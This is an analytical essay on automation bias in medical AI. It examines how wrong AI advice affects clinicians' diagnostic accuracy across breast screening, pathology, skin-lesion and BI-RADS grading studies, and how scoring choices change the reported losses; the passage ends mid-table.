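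The share of cases with disease also affects the criterion. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe put this share at about 0.4% in North American breast screening, while the test set in Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had one cancer for every healthy case. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added cancers to a radiology practice's normal screening work, bringing the share to about 1%. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory set with many more cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes this effect as a shift in criterion. Putting a different disease share into the accuracy formula therefore gives only a rough estimate of accuracy in practice, because the formula holds sensitivity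 and specificity fixed.

### Fewer cancers found, but also fewer false alarms

The 32-point fall in mammography readers' sensitivity, from 71% without AI advice to 39% with wrong advice, comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study by Yan Chen's team. The ten readers worked in the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Of the 60 cases, 40 (67%) were cancers. The AI missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy cases, so half the cases it got wrong were cancers.

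Sensitivity fell on the cancers the AI missed, but median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on its false alarms. If we treat these medians as averages, accuracy over all 28 wrong-AI cases fell 7 points, from 46% to 39%. With one missed cancer for every 90 false alarms, as in real screening, the same changes would have raised accuracy by about 17 points. The mix of errors can thus change the size or even the direction of a wrong-AI accuracy loss, and accuracy can rise even when readers find a much smaller share of the cancers.

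On these medians, c rose from −0.68 to 0 and d′ fell from −0.25 to −0.56, so the main change was that readers became less willing to say yes. A negative d′ is unusual and means that readers flagged healthy cases more often than cancers. They did so even without the AI (79% against 71%), so the cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too.

It seems odd that false alarms from an AI would make readers raise fewer of their own. One possible reason is that the AI marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so even regions with low scores were marked. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, but only two did with it. The study counts these marks as false alarms, but readers who already suspected a region may have taken a score of 35 as a sign that it was probably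 normal.

Everyone read without the AI first, so greater caution about flagging cases in the second session could also explain the fall in sensitivity and rise in specificity. The set contained only six healthy cases on which the AI was right, too few to check this well. The eye-tracking data give some support to an effect of the AI. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and Hall quotes Taib as saying that correct suggestions did not change how readers searched. But the difference is small, and the data don't show which cancers a reader missed because of the AI.

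With a specificity of 39%, readers still flagged 61% of these healthy cases. That was better than they did without the AI, but it doesn't support Hall's further conclusion that they handled false alarms well and kept "good specificity".

Readers in another study reacted to false alarms in the opposite way. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked a normal vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Specificity may have fallen by less than 40 points among the inexperienced readers, because a reader who moves one step up the suspicion scale may still decide there is no aneurysm.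 But the drop shows that false alarms can make readers more willing to say yes, at least when they lack experience.

### Losses in both directions

In other tasks, both kinds of wrong advice reduce accuracy. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2026), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 American hospital clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of these conditions or none, so each case required three yes-or-no decisions.

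Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 used *selective prediction*, in which the system withholds predictions likely to do harm and tells the clinician that it defers to them. The main results compare wrong advice with no advice on an "inaccurate subset" of 28 predictions about 23 patients, although the AI was right about 10% of the time on this subset. The last two rows are calculated from the reported error rates.

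| Inaccurate subset | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False-negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| d′ | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| c | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Jabbour and colleagues don't report what share of cases in the subset had the disease, but this matters less here than in the mammography study. Wrong advice lowered sensitivity by 10 points and specificity by 15, so the accuracy loss should be between 10 and 15 points whatever the share. The reported loss is 12 points. The criterion barely moved, while d′ fell almost to zero. The fall in d′ doesn't prove that clinicians understood the cases less well, because following wrong advice in both directions has the same effect.

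The last column shows that an AI can affect decisions without giving any advice. When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians' false-positive rate was about the same as without AI, but they left 42% of the conditions untreated, up from 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the predictions shown for other diagnoses may have made those diagnoses come to mind more easily.

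A researcher who treated the withheld predictions as unaided decisions would find an accuracy loss of 5 points (55 minus 50) instead of 12, and no increase in missed treatment. The unaided baseline therefore has to come from a session without the AI. In this experiment, that session always came first, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison.

### Accuracy figures that combine the two errors

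Studies often report one accuracy loss for misses and false alarms combined. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Nine of the 21 examinations (43%) did. The AI had done well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of these 21, so its errors were natural.

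Each participant received three examinations. They answered first without help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its yes-or-no verdict with a confidence percentage. In this before-and-after comparison, accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. The loss was 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Rainey and colleagues don't divide these losses into misses and false alarms, so the result could differ for a set of examinations with the same share of diseased cases but a different mix of AI errors.

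The two accuracies also measure slightly different things. The unaided answers are about individual images, and the final answers are about whole examinations with two or more images. An abnormality may be visible from only one angle, so participants had more information when they gave their final answers. The comparison may therefore understate the harm from wrong advice.

The size of the loss also depends on how the answers are averaged. The researchers calculated accuracy for each examination and then took the mean. If all answers count equally, accuracy on the wrong-AI examinations fell from 58.0% (148 of 255) to 56.5% (52 of 92), a loss of 1.5 points. (The published table has 225 instead of 255, but its other totals add up only with 255.) The only statistically significant changes in accuracy were on examinations where the AI was right and on those with an abnormality. The 4.8-point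 loss could easily be chance, and so could the larger loss among students.

Unaided accuracy across all examinations was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance with two possible answers, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone. Unusually, participants were more accurate unaided on examinations the AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%). A poor AI can evidently fail on cases that people find easier.

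Results reported as odds are even harder to convert into an accuracy loss. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). They worked first without AI, then made 1,338 decisions with it. The odds of a right answer were ten times as high with correct advice as with wrong advice. The study had an unaided baseline, but this odds ratio compares correct advice with wrong advice.

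An odds ratio of 10 is consistent with many different losses in accuracy. If readers are right 50% of the time with wrong advice, it implies that they are right 91% of the time with correct advice, a gap of 41 percentage points. If they are right 80% of the time with wrong advice, it implies 98% with correct advice, a gap of 18 points. The abstract describes participants as "ten times more likely" to be correct, but in the first example they are less than twice as likely. The abstract doesn't give the loss in percentage points or the share of wounds that were macerated.

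In an earlier study by the same group, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) showed 210 nurses and physicians six wound images without AI advice and six with it, and half of the advice was wrong. Participants agreed with the wrong advice about 39% of the time, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. In a yes-or-no task, that makes their accuracy about 61%. Clinicians in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* were right 79% of the time without AI, which suggests that wrong advice lowers accuracy by about 18 points. This estimate is rough because the participants and images may differ between the studies, and the 2024 paper doesn't report the disease share either.

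Participants without certified training in wound care agreed with wrong advice 46% of the time, compared with 29% for those with it. Part of this 17-point gap may be due to trained participants making fewer mistakes of their own, rather than deferring less to the advice.

### Misses that the clinician and the AI share

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of throat biopsies, separates shared errors from errors that the AI could have caused. Eight French pathologists read 115 slides with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. Some started with the AI and others without it, assigned at random, so a general change between sessions was less likely to bias the comparison than in the mammography study. The pathologists chose among four grades, from normal tissue to invasive carcinoma, but the results for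 carcinoma can be read as a yes-or-no task. The disease share was 34% (39 of 115 slides).

The pathologists missed carcinoma in 35 of 312 AI-assisted readings, and the AI had also missed it in 19 of those 35. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues call these 19 "induced errors", but the same pathologist recognised the carcinoma without AI in only five of them. In the other 14, the pathologist missed it both with and without AI, so the AI's advice didn't turn a correct reading into a miss.

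All 19 shared misses came from six slides, which the eight pathologists read a total of 48 times with the AI. Five new misses in 48 readings is a sensitivity loss of at most 10 points, and the net loss is smaller if any pathologist recognised a carcinoma with the AI that they had missed without it. Counting all 19 shared misses would have put the loss at almost 40 points.

The interface showed that the AI's confidence was low on all six slides. Two less experienced pathologists still followed its advice and diagnosed normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia, an early abnormality. A specialist who followed it diagnosed high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake because it is closer to cancer. A yes-or-no score counts either mistake as one missed carcinoma.

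Across all the carcinoma slides, sensitivity rose from 82.7% to 88.8% with the AI, a net drop of about 19 missed readings after counting the five new ones. The AI's false alarms did little harm, as the pathologists' specificity for carcinoma was 94.1% without the AI and 94.7% with it. The paper describes three slides of high-grade dysplasia that the AI called carcinoma, all of which the pathologists corrected, but the AI's reported specificity implies six false alarms.

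## Choosing among several skin-lesion diagnoses

An AI that chooses among seven diagnoses can give six wrong answers for each patient, and some are more believable or more harmful than others. A doctor who mistakes a melanoma for a mole may leave it in place, while one who mistakes it for another skin cancer will probably still remove it. Both errors lower accuracy by the same amount.

### The experiment behind the 6.3-point loss

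Tschandl and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on a public collection of images of pigmented skin lesions in seven categories. They class three as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a combined category of actinic keratoses and intraepithelial carcinomas (growths in the outer layer of the skin). The four benign categories are moles, benign keratoses (harmless scaly or warty growths), dermatofibromas (small fibrous lumps), and vascular lesions (clusters of blood vessels).

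In the first experiment, 302 people from 41 countries diagnosed batches of 28 images, four from each category. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists. Participants answered first without help and then with one of four kinds of support. Three came from the network: a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth showed how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

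The network's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but neither its malignancy probability nor the similar images improved accuracy. A malignancy probability can suggest that a lesion is cancer, but not which of the three malignant categories it belongs to.

The network alone would have done about as well as the raters it helped. It recognised 77.7% of lesions in its own test images, averaged over the categories. That average is a fair guide to how it would have done on the raters' batches, which contained equal numbers from each category. Tschandl and colleagues write that good AI support is more accurate than either the AI or physicians alone, but the clearest evidence for this comes from groups. When they combined the votes of three to five raters with the network's probabilities, 81.0% of diagnoses were right, against 76.9% for the network alone.

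The equal numbers also affected the size of the gain. Accuracy rose most, by 31.5 points, on actinic keratoses and intraepithelial carcinomas. These made up a seventh of every batch but only 3% of the 1,412 images that raters saw, so the average gain would probably be smaller in a more natural mix. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a later experiment with images from the same test set, but in batches of ten that included three moles and two melanomas. dermsquared's *AI Model Can Aid Physicians in Skin Cancer Diagnoses* puts the improvement from that experiment's AI, PanDerm, at 11 percent. Because the mix of lesions differed, the gap between this figure and the earlier 13.3-point gain is weak evidence of which AI helps more.

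The first experiment also gives some evidence that people defer more when they are guessing. Tschandl and colleagues treated an answer as confident if it was faster than the rater's own average. When experts disagreed with the network's top choice, they changed 30% of their confident diagnoses and 54% of the others. However, speed is a rough measure of confidence, and the confidence intervals for the two percentages overlap. The least experienced raters tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were confident.

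### Two wrong outputs in each test

In the second experiment, 155 raters saw only the seven-probability display. On some images where the network's top choice was right, the researchers switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The raters' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the network's ordinary outputs and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the switched ones.

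According to the methods, each test contained one image per diagnosis with an unaltered output, two images with switched outputs and eight skin photographs that patients had taken themselves. The wording is slightly ambiguous, but it most naturally means that 2 of 17 images, or 12%, carried a switched output. The 6.3-point loss appears to describe the switched images alone, because the researchers plotted ordinary and switched outputs separately and accuracy moved in opposite directions. If they had averaged the loss over all 17 images, 6.3 points could have meant a loss of more than 50 points on the two switched images.

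With only two switched images per test, a rater's accuracy on them can change only by 0, 50 or 100 points in a single test. The median loss of 6.3 points therefore suggests that some raters took the test several times, and it may be far from the mean loss. For example, if 45% of raters lost nothing, 10% lost 6 points and 45% lost 50 points, the median loss would be 6 points but the mean would be 23. The statistical test shows very clearly that losses outweighed gains, but it doesn't give the mean. Many other studies report mean accuracies, so the skin-lesion loss may look small partly because it is a median.

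The 6.3 points also exclude the network's natural errors. At its usual accuracy, the network would get one or two of the seven unaltered test-set images wrong. Any harm from those errors lowers the 9.5-point gain instead.

The published figure also doesn't include raters' unaided accuracy on the switched images, so nobody can calculate a relative loss from it. These images were probably easier than average, because the researchers switched outputs only where the network had been right. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, dermatologists detected melanoma with 90% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity on images that every network had classified correctly. They did much worse on images that were difficult for the networks. Mislabelling probably doesn't explain this, since tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult images with traceable labels. Without advice, raters would therefore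 probably have been more accurate on the switched images than on images the network had actually misclassified, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy by more.

### How believable a random error is

When the AI's wrong diagnosis is chosen at random, all six wrong options are equally likely, so the AI is as likely to label a melanoma a vascular lesion as a mole. Natural errors tend to confuse lesions that look alike, such as melanomas and moles, or actinic and benign keratoses. An experienced rater can often dismiss a random error at a glance, so random errors would reduce accuracy less than natural ones.

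The probabilities on the screen may have had the opposite effect. In the first experiment, raters who disagreed with the network usually kept their own diagnosis only if the network ranked it second or third. They also changed their minds more often when the network gave its top choice a much higher probability than theirs. If the researchers simply swapped the probabilities of the right diagnosis and a random wrong one, the right diagnosis was equally likely to rank anywhere from second to seventh. It would have ranked fourth or lower two times in three, with a probability close to zero. When a network makes a natural error, the right diagnosis is more often a close second.

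The switched outputs thus gave an unlikely label unusually strong numerical support. Tschandl and colleagues did not compare these outputs with natural errors, so it is unclear whether the unlikely label or the strong numerical support had the larger effect.

Some random errors also call a malignant lesion benign, or the reverse. Four of the six wrong labels for a malignant lesion are benign, and three of the six for a benign lesion are malignant. With equal numbers of images in each category, 57% of random errors are of this kind. The other 43% give the wrong diagnosis but are still right about whether the lesion is malignant, so they count as wrong AI advice when researchers score all seven categories, but not when they score only benign versus malignant.

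### The same answers scored two ways

The table below uses invented numbers to show what happens when researchers merge the categories. A reader sees ten images of each of four kinds of lesion and may choose any of the seven diagnoses, but uses only four. The AI is wrong on all 40 images. Each cell gives the number of answers before and after the reader sees the AI's output. In every row, the reader switches from the right answer to the AI's diagnosis on two images.

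| True diagnosis | AI's answer | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Mole | Benign keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Mole | 6 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | 1 → 3 | 7 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Mole | Melanoma | 2 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Benign keratosis | Mole | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 4 | 6 → 4 |

| Scoring of the same answers | Before | After | Loss | Relative loss |
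|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis | 65.0% | 45.0% | 20 points | 31% |
| Benign or malignant | 77.5% | 67.5% | 10 points | 13% |

Merging the diagnoses into benign and malignant halves the loss from 20 points to 10, because four of the eight harmful switches stay within the same category. If all eight had crossed between benign and malignant, the loss would be 20 points on either scoring. If none had, the benign-or-malignant loss would be zero, even though the reader followed the AI just as often. Relative loss doesn't correct for this dependence on which diagnoses the reader switches between.

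Wrong advice can even improve the benign-or-malignant score. The reader has called two basal cell carcinomas benign keratoses. If the reader follows the AI's wrong advice and changes both to melanoma, the diagnoses are still wrong, but both lesions are now correctly classed as malignant. Exact accuracy stays at 45.0%, while benign-or-malignant accuracy rises to 72.5%, reducing the loss on that measure to 5 points.

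Merging the seven diagnoses into two categories also raises the accuracy expected from guessing evenly among the seven from 14% to about 51%, if all seven are equally common. A seven-way loss converted to two categories after the experiment is not equivalent to a loss from a yes-or-no task, because the reader was choosing among seven diagnoses and saw an AI output that named one of them.

An AI can shift raters from a benign to a malignant diagnosis more easily than the reverse. In Tschandl and colleagues' first experiment, when raters switched between the two, their average cut-off on the network's malignancy probability was below 25%, not 50%. Raters can therefore change a diagnosis to malignant even when the network's output indicates that the lesion is probably benign.

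### Lay people and physicians on different tasks

The kind of task matters even more when researchers compare different groups of people. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) found that wrong advice misled lay people but not primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department, used the heading "Expertise as a firewall" for the section on the physicians' resilience in its article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

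The 623 lay people decided whether a lesion was a melanoma or a mole, while the 153 physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for images of skin disease, mainly eczema, pityriasis rosea (a common rash), Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The physicians' text box offered completions from a list of 445 diseases.

| | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Melanoma or mole | Diagnosis in free text |
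| Unaided accuracy | 69.7% | 11.5% (first diagnosis) |
| Accuracy with AI, all images | 75.8% | About 33% (first diagnosis) |
| Images with wrong AI, out of 12 | 2 | 2.5 on average |
| Change when the AI was wrong | −14.6 to −21.1 points | No clear change |

The AI's errors occurred naturally, but the researchers selected images so that every lay person saw exactly two errors. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. GPT-4V generated reasons for whatever diagnosis it received, right or wrong.

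Lay people's accuracy fell 14.6 points when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis without an explanation and 21.1 points when it included a written one. Written explanations also brought the largest gain when the AI was right, 13.4 points compared with 8.6 without an explanation. Because the AI was right on ten of the twelve images, written explanations produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points. If the AI had been wrong on half the images, they would have lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points, compared with about 3 without an explanation.

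The physicians had far less accuracy to lose because they started at only 11.5%. If lay people's unaided accuracy was also about 70% on the images the AI got wrong, they gave up roughly 21% to 30% of their correct answers. Physicians who gave up the same share would have lost only 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and those who always followed wrong advice could have lost at most 11.5 points.

The experiment was too small to detect a loss of that size. The physicians saw about 380 images with wrong AI advice, and at 11.5% accuracy they would have diagnosed about 44 of them correctly without help. Only around half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI output, which leaves about 22 correct answers that wrong advice could visibly overturn. Most physicians who followed a wrong suggestion would have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, which doesn't change accuracy.

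In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains the contrast by saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training. This may be true, but clinicians' initial diagnoses in this experiment were usually wrong. Xu and colleagues also write that the two studies are not directly comparable.

### The medical-student comparison

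To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same free-text task as the physicians. They report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They classed participants as "deferential" if their final answers were right only on images where the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

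This comparison is much better than the one with lay people, because the task is the same. But the definition of "deferential" also includes people who don't know the answer. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance of getting every image wrong on which the AI is wrong, and would then count as deferential if they got any other image right. A lay person who ignores the AI on the melanoma task has only about a 9% chance of getting both such images wrong.

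A small difference in knowledge could therefore produce the gap between students and physicians. If students were right 8.4% of the time unaided, about 80% of them would miss every wrong-AI image even without AI advice. That is 6 to 7 percentage points more than among physicians, even if both groups deferred equally. The researchers adjusted for self-rated knowledge and years of experience, but not for unaided accuracy. The same problem affects their finding that deferential participants were less accurate unaided, since less accurate people are more likely to meet the definition of deferential by chance.

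*The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* reports results for lay people and general physicians on the same task, which had many possible skin diseases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 36.8% of cases and the lay people's in 19.2%, although they could search the internet, so expertise clearly improves accuracy on this task. But if wrong advice made lay people at this level give up 21% to 30% of their right answers, their accuracy would fall by only 4 to 6 percentage points. The change of task alone would make lay people look far more resilient than they did when judging melanomas.

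Tschandl and colleagues' results also suggest that expertise does not strongly protect against wrong AI advice. All their experience groups did worse with switched outputs, including raters with more than ten years of experience, though that group had only 14 people. These raters chose from the same seven diagnoses as the novices and knew enough for a loss of accuracy to be visible.

The order of advice may matter for physicians too. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that written explanations produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw them before making their own diagnosis. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher in that group than among those who answered first. However, the study's supplement reports no significant difference between the two orders for physicians, and the measure has the weakness already described.

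The difference between lay people and physicians is therefore better evidence of a difference between the two tasks than of an effect of expertise. The student comparison modestly supports an effect of expertise, but the size of that effect is uncertain. A direct test would give physicians the melanoma-or-mole images. They would get many more of these right without advice, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy by more.

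### Rankings that depend on the scoring

Whether a specialist or an AI is more accurate can also depend on how researchers score the answers. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), by Julien Anriot and colleagues in France, compared 652 physicians with three AI systems. The 1,117 cases included rare and atypical lesions, and physicians read random sets of 100. They worked without AI advice, so the study doesn't measure accuracy loss from wrong advice, but it shows how much the choice of categories affects the comparison.

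| | Exact diagnosis, nine categories | Benign or malignant, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 65.9% | 65% |
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% | Not given |
| PanDerm, images only | 72.2% | 82% |

The most experienced physicians beat every AI system at exact diagnosis. The image-only version of PanDerm had the highest *balanced accuracy* (the average of sensitivity and specificity) at telling benign lesions from malignant ones. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a specificity of 94% for this version and 65% for physicians. The most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity, so they did best if the priority was to miss as few cancers as possible.

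On average, physicians missed more cancers than PanDerm and also raised more false alarms. PanDerm's balanced accuracy of 82% and specificity of 94% imply a sensitivity of about 70%, and the same calculation gives about 65% for physicians. For physicians as a whole, these averages don't support the explanation McNulty (2026) gives in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, that their specificity was low because they accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers.

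Merging the diagnoses into benign and malignant probably does not fully explain the change in ranking. Anyone who gives the exact diagnosis is also right about malignancy, so merging can only raise overall accuracy or leave it the same. Physicians gave the exact diagnosis in 65.9% of cases, yet their sensitivity and specificity for malignancy were both only about 65%. If both scores came from the same answers, almost every wrong diagnosis must have mistaken a benign lesion for a malignant one or the reverse. That is unlikely, so the researchers may have collected or averaged the malignancy answers differently.

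*Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis*, an earlier study, shows a similar pattern. Attending physicians gave the right first diagnosis 65.4% of the time, averaged over the disease categories, compared with 42.6% for the algorithm. But the algorithm performed about as well as 44 dermatologists at judging malignancy. That comparison used different doctors and cases, so the scoring may explain only part of the difference.

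The choice of categories also determines which images count as wrong-AI cases. PanDerm's exact diagnosis was wrong in about 28% of cases. If 40% of the lesions were malignant, PanDerm would be wrong about malignancy in only about 16% of cases, given a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Researchers who selected its errors by exact diagnosis would then include many images on which it was right about malignancy, so wrong advice would look less dangerous than if they had selected only errors about malignancy.

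## Ordered grades: BI-RADS and Gleason

BI-RADS grades for mammograms and Gleason grades for prostate biopsies have a natural order, unlike skin diagnoses such as melanoma, mole and keratosis. A wrong grade can be too high or too low, by one step or several, but the 36.8-point loss in mammography was measured with exact-match accuracy, which counts all these errors equally.

### What the grades mean

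The meanings of the BI-RADS categories below come from *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), an article for patients.

| BI-RADS category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not yet possible to judge | More imaging |
| 1 | No noticeable abnormality | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | A repeat check before the next annual mammogram |
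| 4 | Suspicious, could be cancer | Biopsy |
| 5 | Probably cancer | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment |

Only BI-RADS categories 1 to 5 form a scale of rising suspicion, and some steps on it matter more to the patient than others. If a radiologist chooses 2 instead of 1, the patient's care doesn't change, but choosing 3 instead of 4 replaces a biopsy with a wait of several months.

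Gleason grading describes how abnormal a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) explain the method in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*. Pathologists number the tumour's growth patterns from 1 to 5, though they no longer report patterns 1 and 2 in biopsies. The Gleason score is the sum of the two most common patterns, written with the most common first. If there is a third, higher pattern, it replaces the second most common one. The score determines which of five grade groups the cancer falls into.

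| Gleason score | Grade group |
|---|---|
| 3 + 3 or lower | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 2 |
| 4 + 3 | 3 |
| 4 + 4, 3 + 5 or 5 + 3 | 4 |
| Higher scores | 5 |

A small difference in what the pathologist sees can therefore move a biopsy by one or two groups. A tumour made up of patterns 3 and 4 belongs to group 2 if slightly less than half of it is pattern 4, and to group 3 if slightly more than half is. If the pathologist also finds a little pattern 5 in the group 2 tumour, the score becomes 3 + 5 and the tumour moves to group 4.

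### The 2023 mammography experiment

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
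|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Accuracy with correct advice | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Gap | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |

The experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives different averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, probably because it counts all work in radiology.

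When the AI's advice was correct, readers with a few months of experience reading mammograms did about as well as readers with a decade of experience. The inexperienced readers evidently relied on the AI. They rated its accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten.

The experiment had no readings without AI, but the deference model gives a rough estimate of unaided accuracy. If readers with unaided accuracy *p* defer to correct and wrong advice at the same rate *d*, their accuracy is p + (1 − p)d with correct advice and (1 − d)p with wrong advice. The difference between the two is *d*, so in this model the gap equals the deference rate, not the accuracy loss.

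| Model estimates | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference rate | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| Unaided accuracy | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Loss against no advice | 30 points | 32 points | 26 points |

By these estimates, wrong advice lowered accuracy by nearly the same number of points in all three groups. The very experienced readers deferred less often, but more of their answers would have been right without the advice. About half of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers would come from correct advice raising their accuracy.

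In the model, both sets of mammograms are equally hard and readers can't tell good advice from bad. If the mammograms with wrong advice were harder, or if readers rejected wrong advice more often than correct advice, the true losses were smaller than the model's estimates. They were larger only if those mammograms were easier or if readers somehow preferred the wrong advice.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each reader with themselves. That comparison doesn't remove differences between the mammograms. Sánchez rightly cautions that an AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases is far worse than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

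The published percentages also suggest that the analysis used 11 of the 12 mammograms with wrong advice. The accuracies of 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% match 24 of 121, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55 answers, and none of the three is possible with 12 mammograms per reader. The standard deviation for the very experienced group, 9.1 points, fits individual scores of 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 out of 11. Leaving out one mammogram barely affects the averages, but the best-known figure for experienced readers, 45.5%, would then be based on only 55 answers from five people.

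### How far the wrong suggestions lay from the truth

Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias" for suggestions that were too high, which averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. These numbers are probably totals over several mammograms. They can hardly be average shifts per mammogram, because a shift of four categories is possible only from one end of the scale to the other. Inexperienced readers followed upward errors more than the other groups did, but the numbers don't measure how large each error was.

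A second experiment, co-authored by Dratsch, reports how far off the wrong suggestions were. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists grade both breasts on 15 mammograms, for 30 grades each. The true categories ranged from 2 to 5. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half were too low.

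Accuracy was 78% with correct suggestions and 28% with wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. A reader who followed every wrong suggestion would have scored zero out of eight on exact match, but six out of eight if grades within one category of the right answer counted as correct.

The readers' errors also resembled the AI's in size and direction. Average errors were largest on the two breasts where the AI was off by two categories. When the AI's category was too low, 73% of the readers' categories were also too low, and when it was too high, 58% were too high. These figures include errors that readers would have made alone, but they suggest that advice that was too low was at least as persuasive as advice that was too high. A category that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis.

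Readers had to click a button to see the suggestion, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms. Their accuracy was 65% when they looked and 61% when they didn't. The 61% isn't a valid unaided baseline for the wrong suggestions, because readers chose when to look and the figure covers all 30 grades. Heatmaps and case details didn't significantly change readers' errors, and neither did videos about the strengths and weaknesses of AI.

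### One set of grades, four losses

The table below uses invented data for 40 mammograms, ten in each of four categories. The AI is wrong on all of them. Each cell shows the number of answers before and after readers see the AI's suggestion. In every row, readers change three correct answers to the AI's category.

| True category | AI's suggestion | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
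| 2 | 3 | 7 → 4 | 3 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
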